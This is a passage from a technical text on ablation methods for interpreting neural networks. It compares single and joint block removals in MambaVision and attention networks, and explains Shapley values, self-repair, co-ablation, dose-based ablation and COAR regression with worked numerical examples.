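where the averages run over blocks and the noise term removes what random variation alone would contribute. By this measure, MambaVision resembles Swin-T. Its blocks are not unusually empty of content, and it stands out mainly because it tolerates losing any one of them. The estimate for the B model is too uncertain to separate from noise, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.46.

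R, the "content share", is not the fraction of the damage that comes from lost content, because squaring C removes its sign. A block whose null does far more damage than its real ablation raises R as much as a block with the same difference in the other direction. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the real ablation did 1.4 points of damage and the null did 10.1. Leaving that layer out lowers the model's R from 0.91 to about 0.46.

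Swin-T's figure also depends heavily on one block. Ablating its first block caused a loss of 6.7 points, compared with 6.3 under the null, so this block adds a lot of damage but little content effect. Without it, R rises from 0.24 to about 0.43. Most of the wide gap between the two attention networks therefore comes from their first blocks. MambaVision-S, at 0.42, is close to both adjusted figures, while MambaVision-T remains lower.

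### Sensitive positions

If the content of MambaVision's blocks explains little of the damage, something else must make some ablations more harmful than others. Kousar and Zia compared the damage with the size of each perturbation relative to the residual stream. For the six attention blocks of MambaVision-T, null damage rose almost exactly in a straight line with size. The Mamba blocks were much less sensitive. Perturbations of about 19 per cent of the stream's length caused 0.58 points of damage at L2B5, an attention block, but 0.08 points at L2B1, a Mamba block.

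Ranking the blocks by their single-removal scores would put the third stage's attention blocks at the top and most of the Mamba blocks near the bottom. The nulls produce much the same ranking, so the ranking is not evidence about what the blocks compute.

The experiment also does not show that attention itself causes the sensitivity. Within each stage, every Mamba block comes before every attention block, so comparing the two types also means comparing different depths. Networks with a different block order could separate the effect of type from that of depth. Hatamizadeh and Kautz trained several versions of MambaVision-T, and one that alternates Mamba and attention reached 81.6 per cent accuracy, against 82.3 per cent for the standard order. An alternating network can therefore be accurate enough to study.

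Only one trained network of each size is publicly available, so the study cannot measure how much the results vary between training runs. Comparing sizes is also difficult. L3B3 is the only block whose real ablation was significantly worse than its null in all three models, but it is the last attention block in T and the second-to-last in S and B.

### Rank and log-probability

The results for the rank of the correct class support those for accuracy. Kousar and Zia averaged log(1 + rank) over the images so that a few very bad ranks would not dominate. By this measure, content effects were at most 0.003 in the MambaVision models, but reached 0.051 in Swin-T and 0.215 in DeiT-Small. The content shares were 0.06, 0.16 and 0.39 in MambaVision-T, S and B, compared with 0.37 in Swin-T and 0.97 in DeiT-Small.

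The small differences in log-probability, which Kousar and Zia attribute to shifts in confidence, were significant for almost every block of MambaVision-T but were unrelated to the effects on accuracy (the rank correlation was 0.06). For L3B3, the real ablation caused more errors than the null, but the null lowered the correct class's log-probability more.

The network's training probably explains part of this. MambaVision-T is right about 82 per cent of the time but gives its chosen class an average probability of only 61 per cent. Its makers trained it on softened labels and blends of several images, which discourage high confidence. Freezing the input-dependent part of the Mamba blocks partly reversed this effect, raising average confidence from 61 to 73 per cent and confidence in wrong answers from 40 to 48 per cent.

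### The direction of the perturbation

A size-matched null has the same length as the real perturbation but points in a different direction. If later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others, that difference becomes part of C, even if it is unrelated to the block's function.

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested how much the direction of a perturbation matters in a small language model. They added perturbations of equal length to the residual stream and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. Random directions changed the predictions less than directions given by the difference between two other activations from the data. Perturbations that subtracted the original activation changed them most. Mean ablation also subtracts the original activation, since Δ contains −x. Scrambling Δ destroys its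 relationship to x, so a positive C may partly reflect a general sensitivity to having the existing signal subtracted.

The null can also be too harsh. Some networks have a few channels with much larger values than the rest, and shuffling can move those values into channels that are normally small. This plausibly explains the 10-point loss in DeiT-Small's first layer. The sign-flip null avoids the problem because it keeps each channel's values at their usual size. In MambaVision-T it gave almost the same result as shuffling, with an average C of −0.005 points, so outlying channels do not explain the close match between real and null damage.

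Kousar and Zia also tried resample ablation, which ranked the 12 blocks in almost the same order as mean ablation (correlation 0.96). Resample ablation can't be used to test whether the damage is equal, because its perturbations are about 1.4 times as large as those of mean ablation. A closer control would add the difference between the block's outputs on two other images, rescaled to the length of Δ. This would keep the natural relationships between channels without subtracting the block's output on the image being tested.

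### Results from a single shuffle

A single random shuffle can be unusually harmful or harmless by chance, even when it is tested on 50,000 images. With one shuffle, three blocks in MambaVision-B appeared to have content effects of 0.12 to 0.14 points. With ten shuffles, the estimates fell to between 0.00 and 0.09 points, and none was significant.

The largest change was in Swin-T's first block, where C fell from 1.65 points with one shuffle to 0.32 with ten. The damage from individual shuffles there had a standard deviation of 1.32 points, so the one-shuffle estimate was mostly noise. Elsewhere in Swin-T, the extra shuffles changed C by at most 0.27 points.

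Ten shuffles per block are practical when the components are large. For MambaVision-T, they add 120 passes, or about four hours at Kousar and Zia's speed, to the 13 passes that single-removal scores require. Ten shuffles for each of the thousands of filters in a ResNet would multiply the running time of a computation that already takes weeks.

### A mismatched reference set

Both the real ablation and the null depend on x̄, so an unsuitable average distorts both. Kousar and Zia tested this by enlarging the images for MambaVision-T from 224 to 384 pixels a side, using the first 10,000 images and four shuffles per block. With averages computed at 384 pixels, C was +0.23 points over all blocks (interval +0.13 to +0.33). With averages computed at 224 pixels, C was −0.005 points, and the content effect disappeared.

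This happened because Δ now included both the image-specific signal and the gap between the two averages. The gap is the same for every image, regardless of what the block computed for it, but it adds to the damage in both conditions. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* had described the underlying problem in 2019, when it reported that changing the size of the test images skews the statistics of a network's activations.

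The mix of images in the reference set also affects how much mean ablation changes a component's output. Suppose a component outputs 10 for dogs and 0 for everything else. If half the reference images show dogs, its average is 5. If nine tenths do, its average is 9, and mean ablation changes its output for a dog only from 10 to 9. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) makes a related point about language models, that mean ablation removes a different amount of signal from each prompt, depending on the data.

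This problem complicates another of Kousar and Zia's experiments, in which they degraded the images with noise, blur, JPEG compression or reduced contrast. Content effects became larger and more common, except under reduced contrast. With added noise, the drop from the real ablation of L2B0 was 4.1 points larger than the drop from its null, while at L2B4 the null's drop was 4.0 points larger. The averages still came from clean images, so some of these differences may come from the mismatch. Repeating the test with averages from degraded images would show how much.

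### Removing groups and pairs of blocks

Removing a single block from MambaVision does little damage, but removing all blocks of one type does serious damage. A null for a group ablation has to account for how the separate perturbations combine. Two perturbations of length 1 add up to length 2 if they point the same way, but only to about 1.4 if they are at right angles. Shuffling each block independently makes the perturbations point in unrelated directions, so their combined effect may be smaller than in the real ablation.

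Kousar and Zia solved this by using the same shuffled order for every block in a stage, which preserves the angles between the perturbations. The table compares these aligned nulls with the real ablations. Losses are in percentage points, and the ratio is the loss from removing the whole group divided by the sum of the losses from removing each member alone.

| Network and group | Sum of single losses | All removed together | Ratio | Aligned null |
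|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, Mamba | 1.06 | 3.90 | 3.67 | 1.80 |
| T, attention | 2.96 | 20.58 | 6.96 | 7.81 |
| S, Mamba | 0.78 | 3.14 | 4.04 | 1.54 |
| S, attention | 1.79 | 9.32 | 5.20 | 3.82 |
| B, Mamba | 0.51 | 2.42 | 4.76 | 0.40 |
| B, attention | 1.08 | 9.10 | 8.44 | 1.10 |

Removing all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T lowers accuracy by 20.6 points, nearly seven times the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. The aligned null, an equally large and equally aligned disturbance, lowers accuracy by 7.8 points, which leaves 12.8 points that such a disturbance doesn't account for. Independent shuffles would have overstated the content effect, because the null then lowers accuracy by only 4.2 points.

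The null's loss of 7.8 points for several blocks together is also 2.5 times the sum of its losses for single blocks, so some of the extra damage from removing several blocks comes from disturbing the network more. But the real ablation had shifted the residual stream by 47 per cent of its length by the end of the network, against 29 per cent for the aligned null. The network amplified the loss of the blocks' output more than it amplified scrambled perturbations of the same size.

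Removing all six attention blocks leaves MambaVision-T with no attention, whereas under the null all six still operate on disturbed inputs. The large content effect for the whole group therefore shows that the network needs attention somewhere in its last two stages, although any one of the six blocks is nearly dispensable if the other five remain. The effect does not show how the work is divided among the blocks.

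Pairs of blocks gave weaker evidence that the damage comes from what the blocks compute. For nine of the 66 possible pairs in MambaVision-T, ablating both blocks did significantly more damage than the sum of ablating each alone. All nine pairs joined blocks of the same type, and seven joined adjacent blocks. Kousar and Zia tested the four pairs with the largest excess, all of them attention blocks, against aligned nulls. Only the pair L2B4 and L2B5 had a significantly larger excess than its null, by 0.84 points. For the other three pairs, the null reproduced nearly all of the excess.

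Kousar and Zia infer that blocks compensate for others of the same type, not just for their neighbours. Their main evidence is that two pairs of neighbouring blocks of different types showed no significant excess. Two pairs are a small sample, and the intervals include excesses of up to about a quarter of a point.

### Block L2B4 on the checklist

Kousar and Zia condensed these lessons into a checklist and applied it to L2B4, the first attention block in the third stage of MambaVision-T. They first checked the reference set, which contained 256 of the test images. Excluding those images from the evaluation changed none of the 26 effects they rechecked by more than 0.024 points, so the overlap did not matter.

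Ablating L2B4 lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, or about 570 more errors, the largest loss from any single block. Both measurements used the same 50,000 images, so chance cannot realistically explain a loss this large. An ordinary ablation study would end here, with L2B4 ranked as the most important block.

The nulls undermine that conclusion. Ten shuffled nulls caused an average loss of 1.29 points and sign-flip nulls caused a loss of 1.35, both slightly more than the real ablation. Neither difference is significant after correcting for the number of blocks. L2B4 also received the largest perturbation of any block, about 30 per cent of the stream's length, and the damage from its nulls fits the straight line through the other attention positions.

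Changing the output measure still doesn't support the original interpretation. The real ablation raised the average of log(1 + rank) by 0.0238, compared with 0.0235 for the shuffled null and 0.0229 for the sign flip. The nulls lowered the log-probability of the correct class by 0.03 to 0.04 more than the real ablation did, which suggests a change in confidence.

Only joint ablations revealed L2B4's content, to some extent with L2B5 and much more clearly with all the attention blocks. Its score of 1.13 accurately measured the effect of ablating it alone, but was a poor basis for saying what the block does.

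The final check tests which mechanism inside a block matters, and applies only to Mamba blocks. These blocks adjust how they process the sequence depending on the image, an ability called selection. Kousar and Zia replaced the image-dependent settings with fixed averages for each position. Doing this in all six Mamba blocks at once caused a loss of 0.79 points, about 20 per cent of the 3.90 points lost by ablating the blocks' whole outputs. The corresponding figures for S and B were 32 and 28 per cent.

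A control experiment tested whether freezing could detect selection where a task needs it. Applying the same code to a small Mamba language model that had to copy random sequences reduced its copying accuracy from 19 per cent to zero.

### Comparing a component with its neighbours

Other researchers control for which components they removed, but not for the size of the perturbation. For example, *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) mean-ablates a few suspected attention heads and compares the result with ablating ten random selections of the same number of heads from the same layers.

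*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) applies a larger version of this test to GPT-2-small. The model read four words, then the first three again, and had to predict the fourth. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 examples, then measured their effects on 100 others. Zeroing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind had an average effect as large as that of the chosen five.

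The five heads clearly mattered more than their neighbours, but it was less certain that they were specific to copying. They had a larger effect on copying than on arithmetic, but the difference was not significant when compared with random heads, and it shrank in a rerun with more examples.

Huang also found a case in which accuracy was less useful than log-probability. GPT-2-small answered 99.5 per cent of the copying questions correctly and none of the arithmetic ones. No ablation could lower the arithmetic score, and on copying, ablating a head could make the right answer much less probable without changing the model's answer. Log-probability captured the changes on both tasks. An ImageNet classifier's overall accuracy is rarely so extreme, but its accuracy on an easy class can be close to 100 per cent.

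Comparing a head with its neighbours does not show whether it matters because of what it computes or because its output is large, since zeroing a larger output removes more from the residual stream. A size-matched null controls for output size, but does not show whether other components in the same layer would have mattered just as much.

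## Why scores from single removals do not add up

Adding single-removal scores can badly mispredict the effect of a joint ablation. In MambaVision, for example, removing the attention blocks together lowers accuracy far more than removing them separately. This can happen when two blocks do much the same job. Suppose the correct-class margin for the beagle picture is 4 with both blocks in place, 3.5 with either one removed and 0 with both removed. The single-removal scores are 0.5 each and add up to 1, but removing both blocks lowers the margin by 4.

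Each block's single-removal score is 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. These scores add up to 1, so removing both blocks should leave a margin of 4 − 1 = 3. The actual margin is 0, which means that beagle only ties with the highest-scoring other class.

### Redundancy and interaction

The interaction is the effect of ablating components together minus the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = 4 − (0.5 + 0.5) = 3

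A positive interaction means the blocks are at least partly redundant, since each limits the damage from ablating the other. The interaction is negative when the blocks depend on each other. If ablating either block alone lowered the margin from 4 to 0.5, each would score 3.5 and the interaction would be 4 − 7 = −3.

Testing every pair of components can still miss redundancy. Suppose any one of three blocks is enough to keep the margin at 4. Removing one or two of them then has no effect, and only removing all three shows that the network needs at least one of them. A full account would include an interaction for every set of two or more components, or 1,013 interactions for ten components.

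The output measure can create interactions too. Suppose an image has a margin of 2 and three components each add 1 to it. Their effects on the margin add up exactly, and ablating all three lowers it to −1. But no single ablation changes the answer, so each component scores zero on accuracy even though removing all three makes the answer wrong.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) found that ablating several attention heads together can change predictions that ablating any one of them does not. It studied heads in vision-language models that favour an answer from prior knowledge over what the picture shows. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5 per cent of the predictions that changed when 21 such heads were ablated together did not change when any single head was ablated. The figure was only 35.3 per cent in PaliGemma 3B, where one head accounted for 60.3 per cent of the group's effect. Single ablations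 still lowered the favoured answer's margin by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so measuring the margin detected contributions that counting changed answers missed.

Single removals can still help predict the effect of joint ones. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* ablated each of the 144 heads in a CLIP image encoder separately and found some whose removal improved image retrieval. Removing all of these heads together improved it further. The single scores correctly indicated the direction of the joint effect, but this does not mean that the gains added up.

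### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. In a network, a component's Shapley value is the average effect of ablating it, taken over every order in which a researcher could ablate the components one after another. There are two possible orders for the two blocks. Ablating block 1 first lowers the margin from 4 to 3.5, a loss of 0.5. Ablating it second lowers the margin from 3.5 to 0, a loss of 3.5. Its Shapley value is the average of these losses, 2, and block 2 has the same value.

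For n components, let V(S) be the output when only the components in the set S are intact. The Shapley value of component c is

φ_c = (1/n) × Σ_S [V(S ∪ {c}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain c, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. The formula averages the component's effect over sets of each size, then averages over the sizes. For block 1, the empty set gives 3.5 and the set containing block 2 gives 0.5, so the value is again 2.

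*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) lists four properties that only the Shapley value combines. Efficiency means that the values add up to the intact output minus the output with everything ablated, here 2 + 2 = 4. The null-player property means that a component that never changes the output gets zero. Symmetry means that two components with the same effect in every setting get equal values. Linearity means that a filter's value for average accuracy is the average of its values for the separate images.

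Even with these properties, the values can predict particular ablations poorly. Efficiency guarantees that they sum to the total change in margin when every component is removed. But subtracting one block's value of 2 from the full margin of 4 predicts a margin of 2 without that block, and the actual margin is 3.5. The values also do not distinguish redundant components from independent or complementary ones, as three invented pairs of blocks show.

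| Pair of blocks | Intact margin | One ablated | Both ablated | Single-removal score | Interaction | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 4 | 3.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Independent | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Complementary | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 | −3 | 2 |

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) makes a similar argument about scores for pairs of input features. In one example, three features are informative only in combination. Each adds half a unit of information if the other two are known, and nothing otherwise. Depending on the index, a pair scores either zero or plus or minus a quarter of a unit, and neither value captures the full effect. The paper instead splits each feature's contribution into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. For the blocks in the table, two numbers would be enough: the loss from ablating a block while the other is intact,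 and the loss from ablating it after the other is gone. These are 0.5 and 3.5 for the redundant pair, 2 and 2 for the independent pair, and 3.5 and 0.5 for the complementary pair.

### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a convolutional ImageNet classifier. They used mean ablation and mostly measured accuracy. The number of possible orders is astronomically large, so they sampled orders at random:

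1. Draw 128 images and put the filters in a random order.
2. Ablate the filters one after another, measure accuracy each time and credit the drop to the filter just ablated.
3. When accuracy falls below a threshold, stop and credit the remaining filters with zero for this order.
4. Repeat with new images and new orders, and average the drops for each filter.

Stopping early changes the values little, because ablating about 10 per cent of the filters at random already ruins the network. A filter can therefore receive credit only in orders where it is removed early, so its value mostly describes its effect in a lightly damaged network.

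To reduce the sampling further when looking for the 100 most important filters, Ghorbani and Zou kept a confidence interval for each filter's value and continued sampling only the filters whose intervals still included the 100th-largest value. They tested this on SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, which they had trained to classify faces by gender. The method needed only 8.7 per cent as many samples as ordinary sampling, and the two methods' values had a rank correlation of 0.988. Early stopping made the procedure roughly ten times faster again.

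In Inception-v3, ablating the 10 filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent. Ablating the top 20 lowered it to 8 per cent and ablating the top 30 lowered it to chance, whereas ablating 20 random filters did not change it. Most of the network's accuracy therefore depended on a tiny share of its filters.

Ghorbani and Zou also estimated filters' Shapley values for four classes: carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell. Ablating the top 40 filters for a class greatly reduced the network's ability to recognise it, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. Ablating filters chosen by Shapley value reduced recognition of these classes more than ablating filters chosen by single-removal score. This supports taking interactions into account, but each class had only 25 test images, so one image changes the result by four percentage points.

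The method is better at finding the top filters than at ranking the rest. Dividing 74 points of accuracy among 17,216 filters gives an average of about 0.004 points per filter, less than the 0.01-point tolerance that Ghorbani and Zou allowed.

The computation took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. It used about 3,000 orders, most of which stopped before 1,500 ablations. That implies up to 4.5 million accuracy measurements, though the paper gives 45 million. At 128 images each, 4.5 million measurements take 576 million image passes, about a third more than running 25,000 images with each filter ablated in turn. The computation produced one value per filter for average accuracy. Sampling the values equally well for a single prediction could take millions of passes of that one image. Shah and colleagues later avoided sampling whole orders by using regression to fit scores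 to the effects of random joint ablations.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) extended the approach in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* to give a separate Shapley value for every number in a network's output. They also showed that redundancy depends on training. In small digit classifiers with 200 hidden neurons, trained with a penalty on large weights, ablating the 40 neurons with the highest values reduced accuracy to chance. In classifiers trained without the penalty, accuracy fell only to 50 per cent, because classification depended on more neurons.

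### Self-repair

In self-repair, later components make up for part of an ablation. This can produce exactly the margins in the two-block example. Suppose block 2 comes after block 1, and the margin is the sum of what the two blocks add.

| Ablated | Block 1 adds | Block 2 adds | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Block 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Block 2 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

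In the intact network, block 1 supplies most of the margin. Its direct effect is 3.5, but when it is removed, block 2 adds 3 more than usual, so its total effect is only 0.5. The single-removal score therefore understates block 1's contribution by a factor of seven and makes block 1 look no more important than block 2, its backup. The Shapley value doesn't distinguish them either, since it depends only on the margins. Only later blocks can compensate for a removed block, because earlier ones have already run.

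Most research on self-repair concerns language models. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) reported the first known case, in a task where GPT-2-small names the recipient of a gift. Ablating all the attention heads that normally supply the name lowered its lead over the giver's name by only 5 per cent, because other heads supplied it instead. The paper identified eight of these backup heads, four of which had already behaved much like the main heads before the ablation.

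Dropout during training might cause the remaining parts of a network to compensate when one is removed, since it rewards the network for coping with missing parts. Ghorbani and Zou found that a SqueezeNet image classifier trained with dropout on its filters withstood the loss of its highest-value filters better than one trained without it, although ablating the top 30 still ruined its performance. Their result links dropout to robustness but does not show that any filter changed its output to compensate.

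*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that a language model compensates when a whole layer is ablated. Later attention layers added more to the answer, and late MLPs that normally suppressed it did so less. Ablating a layer still had a total effect, but a much smaller one than it would have had without this compensation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the same kind of compensation, called self-repair, for single attention heads in Pythia-1B on a million words and word fragments. Self-repair was common in later layers but incomplete, and it occurred even for heads in the last layer, which have no attention or MLP layers after them.

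The final normalisation step can partly repair the loss of a component even when no other component acts as a backup. Suppose the residual stream holds 3 units of evidence for the answer and 4 units of something unrelated. Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so normalisation scales the evidence to 3/5 = 0.6. If a component that supplied 1 unit of evidence is removed, the length shrinks to √(4 + 16) ≈ 4.47, and the evidence becomes 2/4.47 ≈ 0.45. With the original scaling it would have been 0.4, so normalisation has made up about a quarter of the loss. Vision transformers also normalise the final sum, so the same arithmetic applies to them.

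### Searching for backups by co-ablation

A backup component that does little until the main components are gone can have a single-removal score close to zero. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no score based only on a component's output, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can always distinguish such a backup from an irrelevant component. The paper's method measures each candidate's effect with the main components present and with them ablated, then ranks the candidates by how much the effect grows.

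In the two-block example, ablating block 2 lowers the margin by 0.5 when block 1 is present and by 3.5 when block 1 is absent. This difference of 3 is the interaction. With several main components, the change in a candidate's effect on the logits is the sum of all its interactions with them, including those that involve three or more components. The method computes this sum from two runs per candidate and two runs shared by all candidates, without computing each interaction separately. Gong and colleagues measure the size of an effect as the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the intact model's probabilities.

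In a test of the method on GPT-2-small's name task, ablating the three main heads lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the single ablations.

The method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Single-removal scores did so 60.3 per cent of the time, and the best method that used only the intact model did so 66.5 per cent of the time. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, instead of the main heads, the method's figure fell to about 40 per cent. The result therefore depended on which heads were missing, not just on the amount of damage.

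They also tested whether the eight top-ranked heads compensated for the loss of the main heads. With the main heads removed, they held those eight at their original outputs to stop them compensating. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held random heads instead, although the random result varied widely.

The evidence is weaker where nobody has already identified the backups. The ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests on four groups of heads in GPT-2-small, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The researcher also has to specify the main components. Gong and colleagues tested only language models, not image classifiers.

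### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating components already counteract the main component's signal in the intact model, rather than switching on in response to an ablation. In their view, the ablation removes the signal these components were counteracting. Testing this idea requires changing the signal in small steps.

Ahmad and colleagues used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail. They measured a main neuron's output on both and took the midpoint m. For a statement on which the neuron's output is a, replacing that output with v gives a dose of

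λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's output unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 replaces the output with the one from the opposite statement. Suppose the neuron outputs 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so m = 4. The usual replacements then give very different doses for the true statement.

| Replacement | Value put in | Dose |
|---|---|---|
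| None | 6 | 1 |
| Resample, from a statement with output 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Mean over many statements | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| Output on the false partner | 2 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |

Zero ablation here does more than remove the signal: it pushes the neuron past its output for the false statement. For doses between −1 and 1, Ahmad and colleagues found that a later component's contribution E followed a nearly straight line:

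E(λ) = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is the contribution at dose 0 and γ is the slope. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, meaning that it contributes more as the main signal weakens. Of the 81 later directions tested in four language models, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the responses at half doses, explaining 65 to 91 per cent of their variation, depending on the model.

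Block 2 in the example would be a counterweight if it always added 3.5 minus six sevenths of block 1's contribution. Halving block 1's contribution to 1.75 would then raise block 2's to 2, for a margin of 3.75. If block 2 were instead a switch that stayed at 0.5 until block 1's contribution was almost zero, the same halving would give a margin of 2.25, lower than after removing block 1 completely. Complete removal gives 3.5 in both cases, so only partial ablation can distinguish the two.

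Gong and colleagues' method compares only two states, so its results fit either account. On the name task, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the straight-line rule, and all seven acted as counterweights. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports more mixed results on the same task. Two heads that normally push the answer down accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair, but the backup heads worked by a different mechanism.

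The evidence for the dose account is also limited. The main experiments used one true-or-false task, and Ahmad and colleagues selected the later directions because they promoted or suppressed words related to truth or falsehood. The response levelled off beyond a dose of −1, and zero ablation can fall in that range. Ahmad and colleagues did not test image classifiers, where even defining the dose would require edited or generated images.

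### Self-repair in image classifiers

Kousar and Zia compare the extra damage from joint ablations in MambaVision to self-repair. Such damage can also come from redundant blocks that never change their outputs, or from accuracy changing only when a margin crosses zero. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing each block's direct and total effects on the margin.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) made a similar comparison in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*. They used CLIP to classify ImageNet pictures by matching each picture to captions containing the class names. When they mean-ablated all the MLP neurons in layer 9 of the 12-layer image encoder and let later layers recompute everything, accuracy was 52.3 per cent. When they replaced only the neurons' contribution to the output through later attention heads with its mean, and kept the attention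 weights and all other contributions unchanged, accuracy was 29.6 per cent.

Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the gap to self-repair. The first ablation did less harm than the second, even though it removed the neurons' influence along every route and the second removed it along only some. This would be expected if later layers compensated for part of the damage. The comparison does not identify which components compensated, and it covers a whole layer at once.

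The method used for language models may not transfer directly to image classifiers. It subtracts a component's total effect from its direct effect, which works when the component writes useful information straight to the output. In CLIP, the MLP layers' direct contributions barely change from image to image, and their neurons affect the prediction mainly through later attention heads, so a test that measured only lost direct effects would detect almost nothing to repair.

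## Fitting scores to many random removals

Shah and colleagues' method, COAR (component attribution via regression), chooses scores to predict the effects of joint ablations. They ablate thousands of random sets of components, record the margin each time, and find the scores whose sums come closest to those margins. Single-removal scores and Shapley values instead start from a definition of what a component contributes, and researchers can check how well they predict joint ablations only afterwards.

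Zhang and colleagues group COAR with two methods for other kinds of attribution, LIME and datamodels. LIME fits a linear model to a classifier's outputs on altered inputs, and datamodels fit one to the outputs of networks trained on different parts of the training data.

### Component models and component attributions

Shah and colleagues use the term component model for any function that predicts component counterfactuals for one image. It takes a list with one entry per component, 1 if the component is intact and 0 if it is ablated, and estimates the margin. The network itself would give the exact margin, but nobody can read it off the network's weights, so the aim is a much simpler function.

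A component attribution is the linear case. For a set C′ of ablated components, the predicted margin is

g(C′) = b + Σ w_c

where the sum runs over the components that are still intact, w_c is the score of component c and b is an intercept. Ablating a set therefore lowers the predicted margin by the sum of its members' scores. Every image has its own scores and its own intercept.

Real networks are not linear in these switches, as the two-block example with margins of 4, 3.5, 3.5 and 0 showed. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the linear form is wrong in principle. Experiments are needed to determine whether it predicts well enough to be useful.

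### The procedure

COAR needs only ordinary forward passes and a regression:

1. Choose the components, the ablation method and the output measure. Shah and colleagues mostly zero the weights and record the correct-class margin.
2. Choose the share α of components to ablate in each run.
3. Draw a random set containing that share of the components, ablate it and record the margin on each image of interest.
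4. Write down which components were intact as a row of ones and zeros, then restore the network.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are m rows.
6. For each image, fit the scores and the intercept by linear regression.
7. Draw new random sets, ablate them and compare the real margins with the predicted ones.

The regression in step 6 picks the scores and intercept that minimise

Σ_i (b + Σ_c x_ic × w_c − f(z, C_i))²

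Here C_i is the set ablated in run i, f(z, C_i) is the margin measured on image z, and x_ic is 0 if run i ablated component c and 1 otherwise. Each ablated network can process every image, so the regressions for all images can share the same table of x_ic values and differ only in their margins.

Many runs are needed because one filter's effect is small compared with the combined effect of the other filters ablated in the same run. In their ResNet-50 experiment, Shah and colleagues used 100,000 runs and ablated 1,136 filters in each. Each filter was ablated in about 5,000 runs, alongside a different set of filters each time, which lets the regression separate its effect from theirs.

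### The fit for two blocks

With only two blocks, a researcher can run all four subsets once each. The best score for block 1 is its average effect over the two states of block 2, which is (0.5 + 3.5) / 2 = 2. Block 2 also gets a score of 2. The intercept b must make the average prediction equal the average margin of 2.75. Each block is intact in half the runs, so it adds 1 to the average prediction. This gives b + 1 + 1 = 2.75, so b = 0.75.

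| Ablated | x₁ | x₂ | Actual margin | Predicted margin | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4.75 | +0.75 |
| Block 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.75 | −0.75 |
| Block 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 2.75 | −0.75 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | +0.75 |

Every prediction is off by 0.75, for a total squared error of 2.25, the smallest possible for a linear function. The single-removal scores of 0.5 are exactly right for the first three rows but miss the last by 3, for a squared error of 9. The regression is less accurate on small ablations in exchange for a much smaller error on the last row.

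The scores of 2 happen to equal the Shapley values. With more components, COAR scores and Shapley values generally differ, because the Shapley value weights every set size equally, while COAR samples sets of a single size.

### The share of components ablated

The fitted scores depend on how much of the network is missing in the sample. Suppose a researcher ablates each block independently with probability p. When block 1 is under test, block 2 is intact with probability 1 − p, so the fitted score is

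w = (1 − p) × 0.5 + p × 3.5

| p | Score of each block | Predicted, none ablated | Predicted, one ablated | Predicted, both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 4.03 | 3.23 | 2.43 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.75 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 6.43 | 3.23 | 0.03 |
| Actual margin | | 4 | 3.5 | 0 |

Each fit is most accurate for the sets that are common in its sample. As p approaches zero, the score approaches the single-removal score of 0.5. A COAR score from runs with 5 per cent of the filters removed therefore describes a filter's effect in a network that is missing a few other filters, which may differ from its effect in the intact network.

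Shah and colleagues found the same dependence in ResNet-50. Scores fitted with 5 per cent of the filters ablated gave better predictions for small ablations, and scores fitted with 10 per cent gave better predictions for large ones.

To choose what share of the components to ablate, they ablated random sets of various sizes and measured how far accuracy fell and how well the margins after ablation correlated with the margins before it. Ablating 15 per cent badly hurt the ResNets but not the vision transformer. They chose 10 per cent for a small ResNet and 5 per cent for the two ImageNet networks.

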